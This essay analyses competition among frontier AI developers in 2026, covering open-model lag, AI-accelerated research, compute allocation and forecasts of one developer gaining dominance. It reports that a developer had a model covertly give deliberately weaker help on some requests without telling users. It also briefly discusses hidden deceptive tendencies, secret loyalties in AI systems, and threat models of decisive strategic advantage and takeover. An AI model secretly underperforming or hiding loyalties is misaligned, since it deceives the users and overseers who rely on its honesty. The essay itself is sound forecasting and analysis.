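The best open models should fall further behind the frontier if high fixed costs are driving followers out, but the lag should stay short if fast following works. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI measured how long it had been since the world's best model was no better than that day's best open model. The lag averaged four months. This test is lenient because it counts an open model as level with an older frontier model unless the older one is better by a statistically significant margin. Requiring the open model to have the higher score increases the lag to six months.

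| Comparison | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's capability index | January–May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| Nine public benchmarks | 2026 | 4–6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | 2026 | 8–10 months |
| Cyberattack tasks, AISI | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Furniture assembly from photographs, Epoch AI | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cyberattack tasks, Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

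The public and private benchmark figures come from *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong. Private benchmarks use secret questions, so developers can't easily train for them. The lag is longer on these benchmarks, which suggests that public scores overstate open models' abilities. The last two rows are from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

It is unclear whether the lag is growing. Epoch AI had previously found an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025. The LessWrong analysis finds that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. For cyberattacks, however, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, which had narrowed by July 2026. The followers have not dropped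 out, which favours Goldstein and Salib so far.

All these measurements give the age of the frontier models that open models can now match. They don't show how long today's best models will stay ahead. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will soon match the large jump in cyber capability that it saw in two closed models in April 2026. GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open model for cyberattacks when it came out in June 2026, but CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged it significantly less capable than the best closed American models.

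A lag of a few months matters more for some kinds of work than others. Second Thoughts argues that an eight-month lag is enough to make a product uncompetitive, and reported in the second quarter of 2026 that Chinese developers had not won a large share of the market. By July, Chinese open models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose among hundreds of models, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). OpenRouter is a poor sample of the whole market because, for example, most Claude users probably access it elsewhere. Price is a plausible reason for the shift. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

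Open models are also moving into more valuable work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that two Chinese models released that summer, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

A leader can still recover its costs if it earns enough before rivals catch up. On Goldstein and Salib's figures, OpenAI's revenue of $13 billion in 2025 exceeded its inference costs by about $8 billion. At that rate, OpenAI would recover the cost of a $1 billion training run in six weeks, well within a four-month lag. Recovering the cost of a $5 billion programme of research and training would take seven and a half months, longer than most of the lags in the table. The leader probably has somewhat longer than the lag, because not all customers leave as soon as an equal model appears.

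The formula for a moving frontier may also explain why the lag is so short. With g and h both at 2.8, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget should be about 13 months behind. If distillation and other copying cut its costs by a further factor of three to five, the lag shrinks to four to seven months, close to most of the measurements. That factor is only a guess at what Epoch AI means by "several-fold", so the agreement may be partly luck. The agreement still suggests that the short lag depends on followers having access to the leaders' models. If a leader kept its best model to itself, as Epoch AI thinks some might, the lag could grow towards a year even if training costs stayed the same.

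## What could give one AI developer a lasting lead

AI developers have so far caught up with one another within months. SpaceX has led for a decade because experience made its launches cheaper and Starlink gave it a reason to keep launching. An AI developer could gain a similar advantage if its models sped up its own research, or if it gained more from using its chips itself than from using them to serve customers.

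### AI that speeds up AI research

SpaceX learned by flying its rockets, whereas an AI developer can have its current model do some of the learning, by writing code and running experiments that help build the next model. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of this work Claude does. The index uses an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

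Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for measuring this and that using AI to judge AI's work carries risks.

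The index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would take 74% as long, making it about 35% faster. Any larger gain would have to come from the tasks on which Claude and the staff collaborate.

In its June 2026 system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic (2026) found no sustained doubling in the speed of its AI progress that it could attribute to AI. It reached a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 5 in July, and also judged that the model was not close to replacing its research staff. Both findings predate the 26% figure.

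The evidence doesn't clearly rule out a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. Anthropic tracks its models on a version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic's scores rose by about 15.5 points a year until late 2025, then 1.9 or 4.3 times as fast, depending on which model marks the start of the new trend. The higher figure depends heavily on one model, Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 was about as far above the old trend as Mythos Preview had been, which looks more like a single jump than a continuing acceleration.

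People also disagree about how much more productive researchers would need to be for overall progress to double. Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, and the company thought a doubling would require a gain roughly ten times larger. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that speeding up the staff's work about fivefold would be enough. If Redwood is right, either Anthropic is already close to doubling its pace of progress or the fourfold estimate is much too high.

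### When the feedback would sustain itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any more researchers or chips. Better algorithms produce a more capable model, which helps to find still better algorithms, but each improvement may also be harder to find than the last. The acceleration sustains itself if

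r × u × s > 1

Here r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs, such as staff and chips. The term u is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point, and s is the number of ECI points a developer gains when its algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient.

Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both roughly triple each year, and estimate s at 6.5. One more ECI point then has to raise research productivity by 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude's score rose by 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Opus 4.8. If AI made Anthropic's staff four times as productive over that period, the gain was ln(4)/16, or about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is very likely too high. In a survey by METR, an American group that tests AI models, technical workers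 reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2% to 4% per point.

So the feedback is probably not yet self-sustaining, but the 15% threshold is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithms improve. If research inputs still triple each year, those estimates imply these thresholds:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
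|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 7% |

At tenfold, Anthropic's 9% would already be enough. But faster growth in research inputs would raise the threshold again, and inputs may well be growing faster now. The feedback is also getting stronger. When Anthropic compared research decisions made by Claude models and human researchers, Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

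The same condition determines whether a gap between two developers grows or shrinks. Suppose that neither copies the other and that algorithmic efficiency A improves according to

dA/dt = k × A^E

where E is the total strength of the feedback. Self-sustaining acceleration requires E to be above 1. Take a leader that starts 20% ahead. By the time the follower has quadrupled its own efficiency, the lead has shrunk to 10% if E is 0.5, but grown to 47% if E is 1.5. Launch never had feedback this strong. Under Wright's law, a lead in experience gradually loses its value once a rival flies as often.

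Even if AI greatly helps a developer build better AI, those gains could run out. AI helps most with work that a computer can check, such as making existing code run faster. If half the computing power used in training goes to steps that AI cannot improve, improving the other half can at most double overall efficiency. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues add that a developer could pull far ahead in coding and mathematics without improving much at other work that customers pay for.

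### Using the leader's model to catch up

The benefit of this feedback can go to a competitor instead of the developer that creates it. Suppose a leader uses each model to help build the next, and sells access to the third. A follower can buy that access and use the model to build a fourth, without paying to develop the first three. A leader can prevent this by keeping its best model in-house or limiting what customers may do with it, and developers did both in 2026.

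Withholding a model does little to slow a rival that has already been doing similar research. In April, Anthropic decided against a general release of Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5. According to R&D World, the two models were about level on GPQA Diamond and on a test of command-line work, and a more powerful version of GPT-5.5 clearly beat Mythos Preview on one benchmark, which tested web research. OpenAI could hardly have built GPT-5.5 in two weeks by studying a model it couldn't use.

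Mythos 5 and Fable 5, released in June, are the same underlying model with different restrictions. Anthropic gives Mythos 5 only to vetted partners. Anyone can use Fable 5, but automatic filters screen for requests about dangerous topics such as cyberattacks, attempts to distill the model, and work on frontier language models, such as building the systems that spread a training run over many chips.

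Anthropic at first had Fable 5 give deliberately less effective help with these language-model requests, without telling users. Fortune (2026) reports that the company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After an outcry from researchers, Anthropic began openly passing the requests to the less capable Opus 4.8 (Understanding AI, *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*). If customers connect their own software to the model, Anthropic blocks these requests unless they set up a fallback.

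The small share of traffic is a poor measure of the effect on competitors, because few customers train frontier models. Anthropic says it wants to avoid speeding up developers that may lack adequate safeguards. The restriction also protects Anthropic's lead, though perhaps not for long. Under the rule in the June system card, blocked requests go to the newest Opus model. That became Opus 5 in July, which Anthropic considers about as good at AI research as Mythos 5. If Opus 5 has no similar filter, competitors had to wait only a few weeks for comparable help.

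OpenAI also has a stronger model in-house. In November it published a graph of how well its models predict text after the first phase of training. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* lists the graph's data points, which include an internal model well ahead of GPT-6.2. The graph leaves out later training, which accounted for most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025, so it cannot show how much better the internal model is overall.

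Withholding a model delays followers until its developer releases it, or until someone else builds an equivalent or steals the weights. This delay matters more as models contribute more to research. Withholding the model also costs the leader whatever customers would have paid for it in the meantime.

### The developer's own use of its chips

SpaceX flies most of its rockets for its own Starlink satellites. The closest equivalent in AI is the computing capacity a developer keeps for its own research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10% of its research computing on the final training of its products and the rest on experiments and unreleased models. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of research computing it used to run its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, and it could still be small if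 it started far below that.

No developer publishes a full, audited account of how it divides its chips between research and customers. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example in which a developer uses 64% of its computing to improve its models and 19% to serve customers, but the figures are only illustrative. Their colleague Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that outside auditors check regular reports of such figures.

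If computing capacity is scarce, Rao's reasoning about launch prices should also apply to AI. A developer should sell capacity only if the sale earns at least the value of the research that capacity could have supported. As AI makes research more valuable, the developer should sell less capacity and charge more for it. This is an inference from the launch case, and nobody has shown that AI prices work this way.

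In a hypothetical example, a developer has 8 units of capacity and can sell x of them at a price of 10 − x each. Each unit it keeps for research is worth v. Selling one more unit adds 10 − 2x to revenue, so the developer sells until that amount falls to v.

| Value of a unit in research | Units sold | Units kept for research | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 6 | 2 | 6 | 8 |

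When research becomes three times as valuable, the developer sells half as much and the price rises by a third. The cost of running the chips doesn't affect the price, just as SpaceX's launch costs don't affect what it charges.

Capacity does seem to be scarce. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a May 2026 study finding that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Zhu found that the price of a constant level of capability also stopped falling in the first half of 2026. But a shortage alone could explain the steady price, even if developers had no use for the chips themselves. Audited figures showing that developers were selling a smaller share of their computing while prices held up would support the inference that they want the chips for their own use.

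AI customers have more alternatives than launch customers do. If the leading developer charges too much, customers can switch to another developer or rent chips and run an open model. Epoch AI notes that frontier developers do not yet use most of the world's AI computing, so other owners have capacity they could sell. These alternatives limit how much a developer could raise prices because of its research.

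Starlink also brings in money every month, whereas AI research earns nothing until the developer sells the resulting model. A developer that keeps both its chips and its best models for its own use therefore needs another source of money. For now, outside investors cover much of what developers spend.

### SpaceX as an AI developer

SpaceX has tried to move from launch into AI. It bought xAI in February 2026, a year after xAI bought Musk's social network, X. Musk controlled all three companies, so SpaceX restated its earlier accounts as though they had already been one company. On that basis, its AI segment spent $12.7 billion on capital in 2025 and lost $6.4 billion.

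SpaceX's launch and Starlink businesses together spent slightly more than they earned in 2025, so the money for AI must have come mainly from investors and lenders. The funding gap has since widened. At the rate SpaceX spent capital on AI in the first quarter of 2026, Starlink's entire 2025 surplus would have lasted about five weeks.

SpaceX gives its AI business an easier way to raise money. Investors who want a share of its launch and satellite businesses have to buy into AI as well, and its prospectus lists the company under the industry code for computer services. Musk can also direct capital towards AI over other shareholders' objections, because his special shares carry ten votes each and give him control of the board.

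Heavy spending on computing has not produced a lead in AI like Falcon 9's in launch. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about eight times as much computation to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used to train GPT-5, which came out a month later, yet xAI did not pull far ahead of OpenAI. Skill at landing boosters also helps little in training a language model. It could become more useful if data centres in orbit proved cheaper than those on the ground, an idea promoted by a source cited in the prospectus.

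SpaceX also leases computing capacity to Anthropic, one of xAI's main rivals. By the reasoning above, the lease suggests that Anthropic had a more valuable use for this capacity than xAI did. Other possible reasons include that xAI wasn't ready to use all its chips, or that SpaceX wanted steady income before its share sale.

SpaceX's position in this arrangement is the reverse of its position in launch. In Rao's model, the rival launch company gains when the leader keeps most of its flights for itself. A chip shortage could benefit SpaceX in the same way, even without the best AI model. Anthropic depends on a competitor for some of its computing, much as Amazon depends on SpaceX for launches.

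### From a modest lead to a decisive one

Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) that a lead of months could be enough for one AI project to gain a decisive strategic advantage. This is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an advantage large enough to let a project "achieve complete world domination". Kokotajlo put the chance that a single project could gain one at 30% or more, even if AI progress was gradual.

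One argument is that, several times in the past 300 years, one country could have defeated the whole world of 30 years earlier, as the Germany of 1939 could have defeated the world of 1910. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast as it was in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of between about four months and three years would be equivalent to those 30 years. A project could get that far ahead without making more discoveries than everyone else combined, because it can use what others publish and keep its own discoveries secret.

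Secrecy alone does not produce much of a lead, though. Suppose ten projects each publish half their discoveries, and the leader makes 12 a year while each of the others makes 10. After a year, they all have the same 51 published discoveries. The leader also has six secret ones and each rival has five, so the leader is ahead by 57 to 56, or less than 2%. If nobody published anything, it would be 20% ahead. Either way, the percentage stays the same each year unless discoveries speed up later ones. Kokotajlo expects them to, but the percentage will grow only if this effect is stronger than Cunningham and colleagues estimate it is today.

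Current leads in AI are also short. The best open models trail the frontier by four to ten months, and the leading closed developers are often even closer to one another. A four-month lead would equal a 30-year lead during the Industrial Revolution only if progress were 90 times as fast as it was then.

Rivals could also form a coalition, sharing their discoveries and shutting the leader out. Kokotajlo replies that this would be harder than forming a trading bloc, because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. A coalition that succeeded would in effect be another leading project. Britain failed to keep its industrial technology secret, but he thinks a company can keep secrets better than a whole economy. The Soviet Union built an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, even with spies inside the American project.

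Funding is a harder problem for a secretive leader, because a project that refuses to sell its best technology needs outside money, while rivals that sell theirs can spend the revenue on chips. Kokotajlo pointed out that DeepMind had survived for years while losing about $1 billion a year. SpaceX's AI segment lost more than six times as much in 2025, which makes investors' willingness to fund losses a more serious limit than it was in 2019. A developer could ease the problem by selling a service without revealing how it works, or a government could pay for the research.

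Kokotajlo predicted that leading companies would "go quiet" as progress sped up, which has only partly happened. They publish few of their methods and hold back some models, but Anthropic and OpenAI both released new measurements of their internal progress in 2026. OpenAI did so knowing that competitors would learn how far along it was.

The research organisation Forethought goes further and asks whether the leader in AI could eventually produce more than everyone else put together. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), it considers growth that speeds up as an economy gets larger:

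Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

where Y₀ is initial output and k sets the speed. With k at 0.1, an economy that starts at 2 grows to 10 in four years, while one that starts at 1 reaches only 1.7. The larger economy goes from twice the size of the smaller one to six times.

Trade weakens this result, because countries that trade freely grow together. A country would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest by cutting them off, and it would lose essential imports at first. Forethought finds most convincing the objection that followers can copy technology the leader had to invent, and that the leader's own companies would want to sell it to them.

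To gain a lasting lead, a company would first have to monopolize frontier AI, perhaps by automating research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips. That would give it control of nearly all intellectual work, but factories, machines and other physical capital are spread around the world and worth about $400 trillion. The company would have to build more physical capital than that before a rival caught up.

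If the company began with $1 trillion of physical capital and had nine months, it would have to double that capital every month, reaching $512 trillion. Forethought estimates that physical capital would take about a year to double once AI could do all human work. At that rate the company would need almost nine years, even if nobody else built anything. Forethought later added that the most advanced AI might speed up construction further, but it still considers the outcome unlikely. It also expects governments to have strong reasons to intervene, since a company with that much industry could use it to make weapons.

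## How many developers lead in AI, and what the launch case adds to a forecast

No AI developer was close to SpaceX's level of dominance in late 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had models of similar ability, and each had topped some ranking within the previous two months. But launch also looked competitive a few years before SpaceX took most of the traffic to orbit, so the current number of leaders isn't enough to predict how many there will be later.

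### Leaders by capability

GPT-4 held first place on Epoch AI's capability index for about a year. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and June 2026. The median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o1 had the longest lead in that period, at a little over three months.

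In many of these changes, a company replaced its own model. On scores published by Epoch AI, OpenAI seems to have led for all but about six weeks between September 2024 and June 2026. Google led for 16 days in spring 2025 and, on a longer list of scores from Epoch AI, for another 23 days that autumn. Anthropic, which had last led in 2024, retook the lead in June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, according to ProPakistani. The lead therefore passed from one company to another five times in 21 months.

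OpenAI's leads were too small to count as dominance, even though it held the top score for a long time. The best score rises by about 14 points a year, so a one-point lead equals less than four weeks of progress. The margin of error for Claude Fable 5's score runs from 158 to 169, and another edition of the scores puts GPT-5.5 Pro narrowly ahead of it.

The lead also depends on the type of work. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 points to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Claude was better at software engineering. By mid-November their successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, were level at the top, according to the newsletter writer Zvi in *AI #195*.

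Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a rival index. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led it in late October, though the model wasn't yet available to the public (Zvi, in *AI #192*). Claude Fable 5.2 then took first place with 65 points, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. On 17 November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra second with 62 points, ahead of Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon with 61.

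Anthropic leads by three points only when Fable 5.2 runs at its most expensive setting. One setting lower, Fable 5.2 ties with Astra at 62, as Zvi points out in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Astra comes first on GDPx, a benchmark of work where AI is especially valuable, such as chip design and finance (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*).

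That gives three leaders by capability, with Meta a possible fourth. When Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026, the model scored 3.3 points below the best model on Epoch AI's index, which put it about three months behind. A new version of xAI's Grok that month scored nine points below the best model, which put it nearly eight months behind, and it also scored below the best Chinese model.

### Leaders by revenue

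Anthropic and OpenAI stand out on revenue. By spring 2026 Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in sales to businesses, according to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones*. Anthropic had hoped to reach a revenue rate of $30 billion a year by the end of 2026 and did so eight months early, while OpenAI had reportedly missed its own targets. Second Thoughts also described the two companies as setting the pace, and cited an informal survey in which fewer than 1% of respondents preferred Gemini for coding.

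Second Thoughts said Google couldn't keep up with the leading developers. About five months later Google topped the Artificial Analysis index, so that judgement was soon out of date on capability. Google may still be well behind in AI sales, but these are hard to compare because most of its revenue comes from other products.

A lead in revenue may not last long either. Business customers told Axios they were avoiding long commitments to one model so that they could switch. Amazon, an early investor in Anthropic, also sells access to OpenAI's models. Launch customers often can't avoid long commitments, because they book rockets years ahead.

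The leading developers' prices suggest that they are competing hard. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a fifth less than its predecessor. Claude Fable 5.2, released earlier in November, costs the same, also after a price cut, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. SpaceX, by contrast, raised the list price of a Falcon 9 while its costs fell.

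### Leaders by lineage

AI risk also depends on how many of the leading models have independent origins. Here a lineage means a series of models that one developer trained without deriving them from another developer's models. Models with a common origin may share a flaw, such as a hidden tendency to deceive users or a weakness that attackers can exploit. The same problem arose in launch when both of NASA's cargo suppliers depended on Falcon 9.

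Suppose three leading models each have a 10% chance of a serious hidden flaw. The table compares three situations. In the middle row, there is a 5% chance of a flaw shared by all three, and the rest of each model's risk is independent.

| Origin of the three models | All three flawed | At least one flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Same origin | 10% | 10% |
| Partly shared | 5% | 19% |
| Fully independent | 0.1% | 27% |

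Models with independent origins are far less likely to all fail at once, but it is more likely that at least one will fail. Independence helps if a sound model can catch a flawed one, or if users can switch. If a single flawed model could cause a catastrophe before anyone reacted, more independent models would add to the danger. Even a modest shared risk removes most of the protection, since the chance that all three models fail is 50 times higher in the middle row than in the bottom row.

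The frontier has three main lineages: Claude, GPT and Gemini. Counting product names would overstate the number, because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are one model, as their predecessors were. Meta and xAI have their own lineages slightly further back.

Chinese models are harder to classify. American officials accused Moonshot, which makes Kimi, and other Chinese companies of training on answers from Claude and ChatGPT. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* notes that nobody outside knows how much of Kimi's ability came from this. A model trained this way could learn some of the original's mistakes as well as its skills, so Kimi may count as a separate lineage for some flaws but not others. Even Claude, GPT and Gemini aren't fully independent, because their developers use similar methods and much of the same public text.

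Having several developers can also help people find flaws. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers merging Western work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) into one project. Competing companies have the expertise and the motive to expose each other's failings. Forethought thinks a single project would probably make it easier for someone to build a secret loyalty into an AI system without being noticed. Merging would reduce the pressure to rush, at least among Western companies, but it might make China speed up. Forethought tentatively concludes that merging would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

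### One firm or one country

Launch has one leading company but two leading countries, while AI has several leading companies in one leading country.

| | Orbital launch | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Leading companies | 1 (SpaceX) | 3 by capability, 2 by revenue |
| Leading countries | 2 by launches (United States and China) | 1 (United States) |
| Main follower | CASC | Chinese developers, about 7 months behind |

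Every model to top Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, and by between four and 14 months, according to Epoch AI. The United States also leads in space launch, where it accounts for about 85% of the mass that reaches orbit.

The Pentagon can avoid depending on one supplier more easily in AI than in space launch. It can choose among American AI developers, but it has struggled to keep a second American launch company flying. Most other countries, though, have to rely on American companies for the best AI, whichever developer is ahead.

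### Using one past case in a forecast

A forecaster usually starts with a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to be informative. If a quarter of past technologies with falling costs ended up with a single leader, 25% is a reasonable starting point for AI. The forecaster then has to decide how far one more case, space launch, should move that estimate.

One simple method uses a beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about an unknown proportion. Beta(a, b) behaves roughly as though the forecaster had already seen a cases with a single leader and b cases without one. Its average is a/(a + b), so Beta(1, 3) gives 25%. Adding a case that ended with a single leader, counted at weight w, changes the estimate to

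(a + w) / (a + b + w)

If launch is fully comparable to AI, it counts as one full case (w = 1) and the estimate rises to 2/5, or 40%. If it counts for only 30% of a case (w = 0.3), the estimate is 1.3/4.3, or about 30%.

These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the starting point. Beta(10, 30) also averages 25%, but it represents 40 earlier cases, so adding one more at full weight raises the estimate only to 27%. Starting from Beta(0.25, 0.75), which represents very little prior evidence, the estimate would rise from 25% to 63%. Even after a full case is added to Beta(1, 3), the middle 90% of the distribution runs from about 10% to 75%.

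The forecaster also has to decide in advance what counts as a single leader. SpaceX qualifies by the mass it launches, but not by its share of launches, which is 21% when Starlink flights are excluded. Similarly, an AI developer could earn most of the industry's revenue while two others had equally good models.

### How closely AI resembles launch

One way to choose the weight is to list the conditions that helped SpaceX pull ahead and check how many hold for AI. The scores below are rough judgements, with 1 for a condition that clearly holds, 0.5 for one that partly holds and 0 for one that mostly doesn't.

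| Condition | In launch | In AI, late 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals couldn't quickly copy the saving | Almost ten years to the next booster recovery | Rivals catch up within months | 0 |
| Thin outside demand | SpaceX ran short of payloads in 2019 | Demand exceeds the supply of chips | 0 |
| Large captive use | Starlink took 122 of 165 launches in 2025 | Developers' own research, share unknown | 0.5 |
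| Weak rivals | Failures, delays and a bankruptcy | Strong American rivals, Chinese ones short of chips | 0.5 |
| Patient public buyer | NASA kept ordering after failures | Patient investors, but a government that delays releases | 0.5 |

The average is 0.3, which gives the 30% estimate.

Copying could become harder. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* predicts that Chinese developers will stop releasing the weights of their best models once these become dangerous enough to threaten China's own security. Other companies would then have to do more of the work themselves. This would hurt smaller followers most, since the American leaders have overtaken one another without access to each other's weights.

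Demand is stronger for AI than it was for launches. Several developers can find customers as fast as they can get chips, so each can fund its next model without having to create its own demand the way SpaceX did with Starlink.

AI developers' use of their own models might come to matter more. Transformer's article on DeepSeek reports that OpenAI plans to run an automated research assistant on about eight times the effective computing power DeepSeek has in total. (Effective computing power accounts for how efficiently the software uses the chips.) If the assistant speeds up research, the leader's internal use alone could keep a smaller rival from catching up.

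Some AI developers are weaker rivals than others. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's newest AI chips to train a frontier model, and that Huawei could supply only 16,000. He expected the shortage to last at least three years. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* puts the American advantage in computing power at about tenfold. Chinese companies may therefore be unable to stop an American company from dominating AI, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can still stop one another from doing so.

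The American government has done little to single out one AI company for support. In June 2026 the White House, concerned about cyberattacks, told OpenAI to delay the general release of GPT-5.6 and approved early customers one by one (Hashim, *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*). Similar concerns had delayed Anthropic's Fable earlier that month. NASA's contracts gave SpaceX time and money, whereas these delays held back whichever company had the newest model. Patient funding for AI has come from investors instead, and they have backed several developers at once.

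The choice of scores has a modest effect on the estimate, which would be 27% with a weight of 0.1 and 33% with a weight of 0.5. The method has a more serious flaw, which is that adding a case that ended with a single leader can only raise the estimate, however little weight it gets. But if those five conditions caused SpaceX's dominance, their weakness in AI is a reason to expect several leaders, so a forecaster who accepts this explanation of launch could reasonably go below 25%.

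### Choosing a case because of its outcome

SpaceX's dominance is one of the main reasons people compare launch with AI, so launch is a biased sample. Suppose someone looks through ten technologies with falling costs, each with an independent 25% chance of ending up with one leader. The chance that at least one of them does is 94%, so a forecaster who finds an example like SpaceX learns very little about how common such cases are.

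The remedy is to choose cases by a rule that doesn't depend on the outcome, such as every industry whose unit costs fell by two-thirds within 15 years, and then count how many ended with one leader. If ten fully comparable industries met the rule and three of them had one leader, the estimate would rise from 25%, the mean of Beta(1, 3), to 29%, the mean of Beta(4, 10). Without such a list, a cautious forecaster might leave the estimate at 25% and use launch only to learn how concentration can happen.

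Marcuzzi and Terzi's other case, the East India trade, had no single leader on some measures, because several national companies sailed the Cape route at once. Counting it as a case without a single leader, at 30% weight, would lower the estimate from 30% to 28%.

### Judging too early

SpaceX first landed a booster in 2015, and it took about eight more years to reach more than 80% of the mass launched worldwide in a year. In 2019 it made only 13% of the world's launches, so someone judging the industry then would have found plenty of competition and no obvious sign that SpaceX would come to dominate.

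It isn't clear which event in AI corresponds to that landing. If it is GPT-4's release, eight years later is 2031, but if it is AI starting to do a large share of AI research, which happened only in 2026, eight years later is 2034. The leading models also still fall short of what would make them most valuable. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

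But followers also catch up faster in AI, in four to ten months compared with about ten years in launch. If concentration sped up by the same factor, the eight years would shrink to between three and eight months, and one company should already be far ahead.

The size of this effect can be estimated too. Let s be the chance of a single leader before looking at current competition. Let c be the chance that an industry heading for a single leader would still look competitive at this stage, and assume that one heading for several leaders would always look competitive. After seeing competition, the chance of a single leader is

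s × c / (s × c + 1 − s)

If we initially put the chance that one developer will come to dominate AI at 30%, today's rivalry should lower that estimate, but the size of the drop depends on how likely we would be to see such rivalry even if AI were heading for dominance. If that likelihood is 80%, because it's still early, the estimate falls only to 26%. If it is 30%, because AI has already had plenty of time to concentrate, the estimate falls to 11%. The drop depends mainly on how long concentration takes in AI, which we can't learn from the launch case.

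### What forecasters expect

In the second quarter of 2026, Second Thoughts predicted that at least one of OpenAI and Anthropic would remain in the lead for at least the next few years. It called it impossible to guess whether either would pull ahead, and suggested they would most likely keep overtaking each other. It argued that success brings a company more investment, customers and talented staff, which lead to further success. This cycle would favour a small group of leaders even if AI never sped up AI research.

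Axios reports that many people in the industry are betting on several winners. One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic was more worried about a single company becoming dominant, partly because governments and large businesses need to be able to choose between suppliers. The investor has an obvious interest in both companies surviving, but the Pentagon has paid for second launch suppliers for much the same reason the investor gave.

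Forethought rejects the idea that Western AI development will inevitably end up in one project. Neither it nor Second Thoughts gives a probability for each possible number of leaders. Kokotajlo's 2019 estimate of 30% or more happens to match the illustration above. But his estimate is for a decisive strategic advantage, which is far more than having the best model or the largest revenue.

Second Thoughts also lists what could upset its prediction. Robots that automate physical work could shift the advantage to China, which leads in making motors and batteries. Automated AI research could have unpredictable effects. Public opposition to data centres or a conflict over Taiwan could cut off the computing power the current leaders depend on. A start-up might find a better approach, but Second Thoughts argues that the leaders would be at least as likely to adopt it themselves.
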